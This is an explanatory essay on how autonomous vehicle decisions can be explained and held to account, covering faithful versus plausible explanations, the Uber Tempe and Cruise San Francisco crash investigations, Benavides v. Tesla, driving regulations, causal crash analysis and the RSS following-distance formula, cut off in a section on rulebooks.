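# Explanation methods for autonomous vehicle decisions: accountability, interpretability and the cost of explanation data

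## How a driving system decides, and what an explanation of it must answer

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck in which software does the steering, accelerating and braking. Some now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. A police officer can ask a human driver why they braked for no visible reason, but when a driverless taxi does the same, the explanation has to come from the software or the company behind it. Researchers have proposed many ways to produce such explanations, such as written rules, coloured maps laid over the camera image, and sentences in plain English. How much any of them can reveal depends on how the driving system makes its decisions.

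### Modular systems and end-to-end models

For more than twenty years, most developers built modular systems, which divide the work of driving among separate parts. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. The localization part works out where the vehicle is on a map. The perception part picks out objects, draws a box around each and estimates its position and speed. The prediction part forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. The planning part generates a trajectory, which is the path and speeds the vehicle should follow over the next few seconds. A controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

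An explanation can draw on the data passed between the parts: boxes from perception to prediction, and forecast paths from prediction to planning. Only if developers choose to store this data do they have a record, but it is in terms that a person can read, such as a pedestrian here, expected there in two seconds. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts this as the main advantage of the modular design, since engineers can pinpoint the part that failed. However, any of the parts may contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. If the perception part does, the log shows that it reported a pedestrian but not why.

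An end-to-end model is a single neural network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, engineers usually train it in two stages. First the network learns to copy recorded human driving. Then it trains on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, with a numerical reward for safe and smooth behaviour. Training adjusts the whole network to correct bad outputs, and the network forms whatever internal representations suit driving. These need not correspond to concepts such as "pedestrian" or "red light". After a crash, an investigator may recover the camera images, the command and the complete network, but hardly anyone can interpret the network's internal numbers. The investigator can, however, rerun the network on the same images or altered ones, which is impossible with a human driver.

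The industry has been moving towards the second design. Nebot and Berrio Perez recount that Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network in the 2024 version of its driving software. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but that putting human values into code proved "really difficult". The robotaxi company Waymo draws the opposite lesson, warning in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that decision making in a pure end-to-end system is hard to understand. Waymo has an interest in that warning, because the standards it recommends would also protect its head start, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out. Elluswamy's remark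 deserves more weight on this point, because he was conceding a drawback of the design that his own company chose. Whether designs that are easier to understand must drive worse is a separate dispute.

Many current systems fall between the two designs. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes end-to-end networks to which developers have added readable intermediate outputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the components of the company's system pass each other both embeddings, which are strings of numbers without a fixed human meaning, and structured lists of objects, their attributes and the road layout. A separate onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory. Such a system can leave a much richer record than a bare end-to-end model. But because the embeddings travel alongside the readable objects, a logged object does not prove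 that the trajectory depended on it. A record from the validation layer could show which trajectory the layer stopped, but not why the main model had proposed it.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a driverless taxi approaches a junction at 40 kilometres an hour on a green light. A pedestrian stands on the kerb, looking at a phone. The taxi brakes hard and stops short of the crossing, but the pedestrian never leaves the kerb. A van runs into the taxi from behind, and the taxi's passenger suffers whiplash.

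Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* relays a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation into workplace-injury records at two American robotaxi companies, Waymo and Zoox. Sudden braking was the most common cause of injury to the people testing the vehicles, and "phantom debris", an obstacle that was not there, often triggered it. Employers have to report only some injuries, so the records show that such braking happens and hurts people, but not how often.

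A video of the invented crash cannot show whether the taxi braked because of the pedestrian, though anyone who watched it would conclude that it did, and they may be right.

### Explanation and accountability

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. A brochure on how the taxi's software works would not qualify, because it doesn't cover this stop at this junction. The paper also requires an explanation to let an observer determine how far a given input influenced the outcome. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) accepts any information that someone presents intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an event. This wider definition suits a message on a passenger's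 screen, but the narrower one is better for a crash because it gives a sceptic a claim to check.

Explanations take time and effort to produce, so people can't demand one for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society generally insists on an explanation under three conditions: the decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, someone can act on knowing it was mistaken, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake. The taxi's stop meets all three because it injured a passenger, the passenger may be owed compensation, and hard braking at a green light is odd enough to raise suspicion.

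Accountability is the duty of a vehicle's maker or operator to give an account of a decision that others can check and attach consequences to. An explanation can help meet that duty, but the duty belongs to people and companies. Omeiza and colleagues describe accountability as an exchange in which one side seeks answers and rectification and the other responds and, if necessary, accepts responsibility. They then give the vehicle the responding role, although it cannot pay damages or change how its maker tests software. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) warn that people may come to see a system that gives reasons for its actions as the party to blame, and that developers could use it as a scapegoat. They cite studies in which people blamed automated systems, including autonomous vehicles, for harm, but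 they argue only that explanations could add to that blame.

Explanation methods are either transparent or post-hoc. A transparent method is a decision procedure whose steps a person can read. Lima and colleagues ask that a human be able to simulate it, explain each of its parts and follow it to its result. In driving, the candidates are rule lists, small decision trees and cost functions. A cost function assigns a penalty to each possible trajectory, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest penalty. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after the decision, such as a program that highlights the areas of an image that most influenced a network's output. Transparent methods have an initial advantage because the decision procedure is itself the explanation. But developers also call some designs transparent without justification. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable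 NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof like any other.

### Plausible and faithful reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg also insist on a distinction that matters more than any other for judging explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the decision. Suppose that the following were true of the invented taxi:

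An explanation can misstate why a car braked. For example, the passenger's screen may read "Braking for a pedestrian" when the log shows that the planner braked only for a falsely detected car in the lane ahead.

The message on the screen is plausible but unfaithful. "Braking for a stopped car" would have been faithful, but it would have sounded absurd on an empty road. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* reports a similar case on a real road, where a test car kept stopping beside a traffic cone and stopped there again after researchers removed the cone.

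Some methods produce such errors almost by design. Take a program that learns to write explanations by imitating explanations written by people. Its training rewards it for sounding like them, and as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, this brings no guarantee of faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends the point to large language models, whose accounts of their own answers are plausible by default because the models learned from human text. The result may be a rationalization: a reason composed from the scene and the action, without access to the process that chose the action. Driving research is exposed to this through its data. Most of the driving datasets that Omeiza and colleagues surveyed contain video of the road and nothing about the vehicle's internal state, and they doubt for that reason whether explanations built on such data will be very faithful to the vehicle. (People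 rationalize too. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that humans are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons after the fact.)

A plausible but unfaithful explanation tends to end the inquiry, whereas an implausible one prompts further questions. Jacovi and Goldberg think the plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences. Their example is a judge who takes the stated reason for a software prediction to be the real one. Careful reading does not help, because a reader who could tell whether the stated reason was the real one would already understand the system and not need the explanation. Testing for faithfulness therefore requires changing the input or the stated reason and seeing whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to models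 that combine images and text. Complete faithfulness is probably impossible because any explanation simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is and for which inputs.

### Who asks for an explanation

The injured passenger wants to be told soon, and in ordinary words, what just happened. Most journeys raise no such question. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) cites a study in which people tended to agree that near-crashes and emergencies call for an explanation, but agreed much less about ordinary driving.

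A safety driver sits in a test vehicle or a partly automated one and must be ready to take over, so a reason that arrives after the vehicle brakes is too late to act on. *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, gives the example of a vehicle that describes an unfamiliar situation before it hands back control. The paper also reports that engineers want to know what the system "believed" and what it was trying to do. Engineers can also use details that would not help a passenger, such as the confidence score for each detected object.

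A crash investigator may have to rely on the explanation in place of a witness. Omeiza and colleagues retell a thought experiment from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl named Molly as she crosses the road alone, and nobody sees the crash. What the vehicle detected, and which road rules and signs it acted on, are then among the few clues to the cause. A regulator has less use for an explanation of what one vehicle did at a single junction than for evidence that the design complies with the rules everywhere the fleet drives.

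Courts need to establish what happened, what caused it and who was responsible. Buiten and colleagues distinguish between claims against producers and claims against users. In a claim against the producer, the injured person must generally prove that there was a defect and that it caused the harm, and how often the rest of the fleet fails in the same way may matter. In a claim against a user, the court must decide whether that person breached a duty of care. It may therefore ask what explanations the user received before and during the drive, because a safety driver whose screen showed nothing unusual is in a better legal position than one who ignored a warning. The sentence that explains a decision to a passenger gives investigators and courts almost none of the information they need.

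### Four questions for any explanation

The people in the taxi case need different amounts of detail, but what they ask comes down to four questions.

1. What did the system register? The taxi may have detected the pedestrian, a phantom obstacle, both or neither. It may have taken the pedestrian for someone about to step out. Each answer points to a different fault, or to none.
2. What did it choose, and over which alternatives? Hard braking looks different if the planner also considered slowing gently and rejected it, or if no candidate trajectory took account of the van behind. Omeiza's own experiments, as Tekkesinoglu and colleagues summarize them, found that answers to "why not?" did the most for people's understanding.
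3. Which factor made the difference? A system can register a pedestrian and brake for something else. The test is whether the taxi would still have braked with the pedestrian gone and everything else the same. Doshi-Velez and colleagues put this among the things an explanation should be able to settle, along with why two similar cases came out differently: why, for instance, the same taxi drove past a similar pedestrian the day before.
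4. Was the choice permitted, and whose responsibility was it? No record from inside the vehicle can answer this alone. It takes traffic law, the maker's own specification, and the history of who tested the software and who approved it for that street.

Legal liability sometimes doesn't depend on the second and third questions. Under strict liability, a defendant who caused an injury must pay for it even if nobody acted wrongly, so the reasons for the decision don't affect who pays. Some countries apply such a rule to harm caused by motor vehicles. The passenger could then recover damages without anyone learning why the taxi braked, and the next taxi with the same software might brake at the same junction. The second and third questions still matter to whoever has to prevent that.

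### Three meanings of "complexity"

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) argues from case studies that explanation techniques can be too complex for the conditions under which policymakers and courts work. The complaint is fair, but "complex" can mean at least three things here, and the remedy depends on which is meant.

The size of an explanation method can refer to the model that does the explaining, which may be anything from a ten-line rule list to a neural network with billions of internal numbers. It can also refer to the explanation a person receives, which may be four words on a screen or a log with thousands of entries. Or it can refer to the data needed to build the method. A cost function needs no examples of explanations, whereas a model that writes reasons in English may need many thousands of driving scenes, each with a reason that a person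 wrote or checked.

An explanation's simplicity, the complexity of the system behind it and the cost of its explanation data vary independently. A very large network trained on an expensive collection of human-written reasons may produce an explanation as simple as "braking for a pedestrian." A planner with a plain cost function can produce a table of penalties for hundreds of rejected trajectories, which is tedious to read but requires no spending on explanation data. A highlighted image takes little effort to view and requires no written reasons, but the network behind it may be enormous. Having fewer components doesn't necessarily make a system easier to interpret. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls end-to-end systems simpler because they have fewer components, but the same passage names lack of interpretability as a significant challenge for them. A transparent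 method can also become hard to follow as it grows. Each rule in a list may be clear, but once engineers have spent years adding exceptions for rare situations, no one person may be able to follow the whole list to its result.

The burdens also fall on different people. The maker pays for explanation data before the vehicle reaches the road. After a crash, the investigator has to spend time on a long log, and the injured passenger may have to hire an expert to read it. If the explaining model is opaque, everyone who relies on its output needs an independent way to check it.

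## What crash investigators, regulators and courts use as evidence

Two American crashes show how much investigators can establish when a vehicle produces no verbal explanation of its decisions. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. Both driving systems were modular and logged data from their separate modules, which engineers used to find specific design faults.

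### Tempe: a fault in the way the parts worked together

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, approached at about 72 kilometres an hour with the automated system in control and an operator in the driver's seat. It hit her at 63. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) comes largely from that material:

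| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary, out of the SUV's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, out of the SUV's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, out of the SUV's way |
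| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The system detected Herzberg with plenty of time to react but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever her label changed, the prediction software discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path from what objects of the new class usually do. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. The software therefore processed a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects and did not predict that any of them would cross. The correct label would have helped only if it had lasted, because the software assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk and could predict a crossing only from their observed movement.

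At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation needing braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. The system then held back the brakes for one second so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. Uber told investigators it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, needless manoeuvres. In effect, it accepted slower reactions to reduce stops like the one that injured the passenger in the invented taxi case.

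After that second, the system was allowed to brake to its limit only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the vehicle sounded a warning and began to slow gently. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it.

The log gave the labels and predicted paths, and Uber's description of the design gave the rules that connected them, so investigators did not need a theory of what the software was "thinking". They needed both sources, because a list of changing labels does not show that the software discarded the tracking history each time. The log also did not show why the perception software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but investigators could still identify two faults that engineers were able to fix. Uber changed the software to keep the tracking history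 when a label changed and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim to the NTSB that the revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is a counterfactual test of the design, although Uber supplied the result and had the most to gain from it.

The NTSB nevertheless gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. A camera inside the car had recorded her looking down towards her phone for long periods. The board's list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. An account of the driving software's decisions would have contained none of this evidence, which came from the cabin video and the way the company ran its tests.

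The investigation had two limits as a means of accountability. First, it relied on the company under investigation. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the factual study behind the timeline, lists three working group members: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and an adviser from Volvo. This gave investigators access to people who understood the system but made them dependent on what those people supplied. Second, the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages, so an injured person who sued would have to prove the same facts by other means.

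### San Francisco: every part worked as designed

After the October 2023 crash, Cruise commissioned two investigations and filed the results with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The filing contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what the company had told officials and a redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports' timelines into one in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

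The pedestrian entered a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan was approaching in that lane. The taxi's software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one. The Nissan hit her at 35 kilometres an hour, in view of the taxi's cameras, and threw her towards the taxi. Exponent calculated that braking at the instant she came back into the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, would have prevented the taxi from hitting her. The taxi sent its braking command half a second after that instant and struck her at about 30 kilometres an hour.

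Cruise had designed the taxi to stay where it was after some types of collision and pull over out of traffic after others. The second error was that the software classified this frontal impact as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi failed to recognise that it was already in the lane beside the kerb. It stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on for about six metres with the pedestrian underneath. It stopped again because her body made a wheel slip and the software registered a fault in the vehicle's motion. One camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software detected them briefly and did not classify or track them.

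Exponent found no hardware or software failure and declined to name a single root cause. Koopman sees the absence of such a failure as further reason to look beyond implementation defects to functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but cannot handle the situation. A search for broken components would have missed the problem, but the logs could reveal it because they recorded both what the taxi had registered and what it then did.

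The logs were less informative about the prediction software, which was a single deep neural network. Its recorded output shows that the taxi sped up by about 13 kilometres an hour while the pedestrian was crossing its lane because the network predicted that she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived. The output does not show how the network reached that prediction, and no log can show whether speeding up was legal. Koopman answers the legal question by citing the California vehicle code, which requires drivers to slow down or take other care when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

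Outsiders can check only part of Exponent's analysis because the published version omits whole passages about the software, as well as the direction the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her.

### An accurate recording and an incomplete account

Cruise had a complete 45-second video, including the dragging, within five hours of the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Koopman believes that remote-assistance contractors knew almost at once, because one told a Cruise interviewer about seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview these contractors and found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging that night.

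Cruise staff planned to play the video at the meetings and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Journalists saw a shorter version that ended before the taxi touched the pedestrian. Senior staff were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that had left out the Nissan, whose human driver had hit the pedestrian first. The correction was true, but it drew attention away from what the taxi did after the second collision.

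California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. That conclusion deserves limited weight because Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, and it interviewed 88 employees and contractors but none of the officials who had been at the meetings. Prosecutors later reached a harsher result. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company agrees to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a criminal case while the defendant meets set conditions. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* says the crash report, submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety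 Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, omitted the taxi's second movement and the dragging. The same article reports a $112,500 penalty from California's utilities regulator, and the radio station KSFO reports a $1.5 million fine from NHTSA.

A better explanation method inside the taxi would not have prevented any of this if Cruise had still controlled who saw the output. The raw recording was not enough either, even where it played properly. Officials needed someone to tell them which seconds mattered and why the taxi had moved again, and the data to check the answer.

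### Benavides v. Tesla: who holds the data

The outcome of the lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* depended partly on whether the plaintiffs could get the crash data. The case concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. In April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, after its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

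The car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes. During the lawsuit Tesla maintained that it could not find the package, but a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyers described the company's handling of the data as a mistake and denied concealing it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned one third of the responsibility to Tesla and two thirds to the driver. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, most of it punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal.

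The verdict does not establish that Autopilot alone caused the crash, and a case about driver assistance cannot settle who is liable when a car has no driver. But the dispute over the data would matter just as much in a driverless case, because an injured person who must prove a defect is at a serious disadvantage when the manufacturer holds the only readable record.

### What the rules require

Legislators and regulators have mostly responded by asking for data and for proof of safety in advance. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, requires each vehicle to store a time-stamped entry when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. For some events the entry includes a coded reason, such as the driver overriding the system by steering. The code can establish who was in control, but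 it would not explain why the system braked for a pedestrian on the kerb.

The newer UN regulation on automated driving systems covers a much wider range of driving and mainly requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Manufacturers must also record data and monitor their vehicles in service. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles similarly combine technical documentation, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests and stored data. A safety case gives the manufacturer's reasons, in words, for trusting the design, but it doesn't explain individual decisions, such as why a vehicle stopped at a particular junction.

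The EU AI Act adds less than its general language on transparency suggests. It leaves vehicles mainly to the EU's separate vehicle-approval law, and the Commission is to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under that law. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions applies to other listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Omeiza and colleagues argue that the EU's data-protection law should also apply, because autonomous vehicles can collect sensitive information such as a passenger's regular routes. That law could help someone who asks how a company used their travel data, but it is a weak basis for asking why a vehicle braked.

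Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires evidence that a vehicle can drive safely and legally without human monitoring before the government authorises it. A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. That company commits a crime if it withholds safety-relevant information from the authorities or gives them false information, and a senior manager can also be liable. Of the Act's rules, the offence of withholding information is the closest to what went wrong at Cruise. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame.

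In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles, including data and a short written account of each crash. The company provides the account, so its reliability depends on the company's honesty, as Cruise's false record shows. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that companies testing automated vehicles be required to submit safety self-assessments, and NHTSA (2020) responded by letter. The planned federal performance standards would set requirements for vehicles and their behaviour, but a vehicle could meet them without anyone knowing how it reaches its decisions.

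### When the law should ask for a reason

Doshi-Velez and colleagues would not count the lack of a general duty to explain as a defect. In Omeiza and colleagues' summary, they define accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision met the relevant standards and to hold someone responsible if it did not. Explanation is one of three ways to do this, and the other two are sometimes cheaper or better.

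A theoretical guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system cannot behave in a certain way. It is the strongest evidence when people can state the problem completely. For example, a developer might prove that a planner never requests more than a set amount of braking. But nobody can completely define careful driving near pedestrians, so a proof covers only part of the driving task.

Statistical evidence suits harms that appear across many cases, such as needless braking throughout a fleet. But an injured passenger cannot use a good fleet average to determine whether a particular stop was a mistake. Explanation is most useful in such individual cases, especially when something happened that the designers had not specified in advance.

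The paper recommends that lawmakers weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of explanations. Engineers need time to build them, a system restricted to explainable decisions may perform worse, and disclosure may expose trade secrets. The paper partly addresses the last concern by arguing that an explanation can identify the factors behind a decision without revealing the code. It suggests holding AI systems, for now, to roughly the standard the law applies to people.

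The Tempe and San Francisco crashes weaken the objection that explanation data costs too much, at least for modular systems. Uber already reviewed its recordings to develop its software, and Cruise had built its own tool for replaying them. Once a company collects such data for its engineers, keeping it for investigators costs comparatively little. The objection is stronger when a company would have to create an explanation that its engineers don't need.

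### Searching a crash for its causes

A log records what happened, but an investigator also wants to know what would have happened if something had been different. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) proposes investigating this by rerunning a crash in simulation with some of the obstacles removed.

The obvious test of whether something caused a crash is whether the crash would have happened without it. This test fails when several causes were each sufficient. If two arsonists each drop a match in a forest and either match alone would have burned it down, neither arsonist counts as a cause under this test. The theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of particular past events, handles such cases by examining combinations of causes.

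Elimelech and colleagues use the theory to look for a *sufficient explanation*, which is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed and contains no smaller set that also reproduces it. They also require that the set include only obstacles the car's sensors observed before the crash, because an unseen obstacle cannot have influenced the steering. The rerun must end in the same type of crash, since the search might otherwise explain a different accident. In their experiments, this meant hitting the same obstacle.

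The simplest version simulates every combination of the *n* observed obstacles, which takes 2ⁿ simulations, or 64 for six obstacles and 1,024 for ten. To shorten the search, the program first removes random groups of obstacles and records which removals change the outcome. It then gives each obstacle a *degree of responsibility* of 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest group found that includes the obstacle and changes the outcome when removed. An obstacle that changes the outcome when removed alone scores 1, and one that must be removed together with another scores ½. The program then adds obstacles back in order of responsibility until the original crash recurs, and an optional last step looks for a smaller set among those added.

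The researchers tested this on 32 simulated crashes in which a neural network steered a car along a track with 6 to 15 obstacles. With 15 obstacles, the exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 simulations and found explanations with a median size of three obstacles. The guided search with the last step took a median of 399 simulations, including 200 for the initial sampling, and found explanations just as small. Without the last step, it took 207 simulations, but the typical explanation grew to between seven and eight obstacles, about half of those on the track.

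How many simulations the guided search saves depends on the size of the problem. With six obstacles, it took 237 simulations against 64 for the exhaustive search, so it was slower. *Why do self-driving cars crash?*, in The Brighter Side of News, repeats the team's claim that the search saves "orders of magnitude". When the sampling runs are included, the largest median saving is about tenfold, achieved by the version that returns looser explanations.

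The method treats the driving software as a black box, so investigators would not need the maker's source code, but they would need a working copy of the software and a simulation close enough to the real scene to reproduce the crash. The experiments avoided most of the difficulty of reproducing a real crash, because their crashes originated in the simulator and no outside uncertainty affected the runs.

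The follow-up paper *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds necessary explanations, which identify what would have to change to prevent the failure. These are needed because a set of obstacles that suffices for a crash does not necessarily show how to avoid it. Yaacov's follow-up, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026), weights responsibility by the size of the change needed. In the taxi case, an investigator could then ask how much further from the kerb the pedestrian would have had to stand for the taxi to drive on. Yaacov tested the approach in two driving simulators.

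A more basic limit for accountability is that the search changes the surroundings but not the driving software, so the causes it finds always lie outside the vehicle. It would have identified the pedestrian as the cause in Tempe, and it might have identified the Nissan in San Francisco. Cruise's executives also wanted attention on the Nissan. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver, and Koopman replied that this was "narrowly true" but not the whole story. To find the discarded tracking history or the misclassified impact, an investigator has to change the software as well and rerun the same scene.

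## Explanations from written rules, cost functions and decision trees

Rerunning a crash with altered software involves less guesswork when people can read the software. Some developers have written a vehicle's planning software as formulas, ranked rules or tables of scores, so an investigator can find the line that made the vehicle brake, change it and rerun the scene. Other researchers fit a decision tree to recorded driving and read reasons off the tree, although the tree did not drive the car.

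### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules in mathematical form. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted to define precisely the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They doubted that test mileage could establish a vehicle's safety. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a vehicle causes no more than one death per billion hours, and testers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They also objected to systems developed purely from data because "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason".

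RSS formalizes five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the car ahead brakes hard and the car behind speeds up until it responds:

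*d* = max(0, *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*)

- *d* is the minimum safe gap between the two cars.
- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the car ahead.
- *ρ* (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least braking the rear car must then apply.
- *B* is the hardest braking it must expect from the car ahead.

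Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 7.5 metres at its existing speed and another 0.4 metres by accelerating. It then needs 34.0 metres to stop from 16.5 metres per second. The formula subtracts the 14.1 metres the car ahead travels while stopping, which gives a minimum gap of about 27.8 metres.

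When the gap drops below that figure, the situation is dangerous under RSS and the rear car must make a "proper response". For half a second it may accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², and then it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. A breach can therefore be explained directly from the rule, as in "The gap was 27.0 metres and the minimum was 27.8, so the car had to be braking within half a second." Anyone with the logged speeds, distances and times can check this. If the log shows that braking began after 1.2 seconds, the car did not respond properly and is responsible under RSS for a collision that follows.

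Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that a car that always responds properly will never hit the car ahead. They argue that the gap must become unsafe before any collision, and that the response then either restores a safe gap or stops the car in time. This proof is a theoretical guarantee of the kind Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe, and it holds only if the car ahead doesn't brake harder than *B* or roll backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification, states safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

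The result also depends on the values used in the rule, so it matters who chooses them. If the rear car's required braking is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum gap in the example falls to 16.5 metres, so a car following at 20 metres breaks the rule at 4 m/s² but complies at 6. A company that could choose its values after a crash could decide whether it had been at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the values to be set by regulation.

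RSS can also check an opaque planner, since its rules don't depend on how the car chooses its actions. If the check overrides the planner and applies the brakes, the rule violation is a faithful explanation of the braking. If the planner brakes on its own, the formula can only be used to tell whether braking was required, and the planner may have braked for another reason.

### Ranking rules that conflict

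A self-driving car has other duties besides keeping a safe distance, and they sometimes conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled these conflicts. Each rule is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the time spent above 45 kilometres an hour. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that the car still slows down as much as it can when a collision is inevitable.

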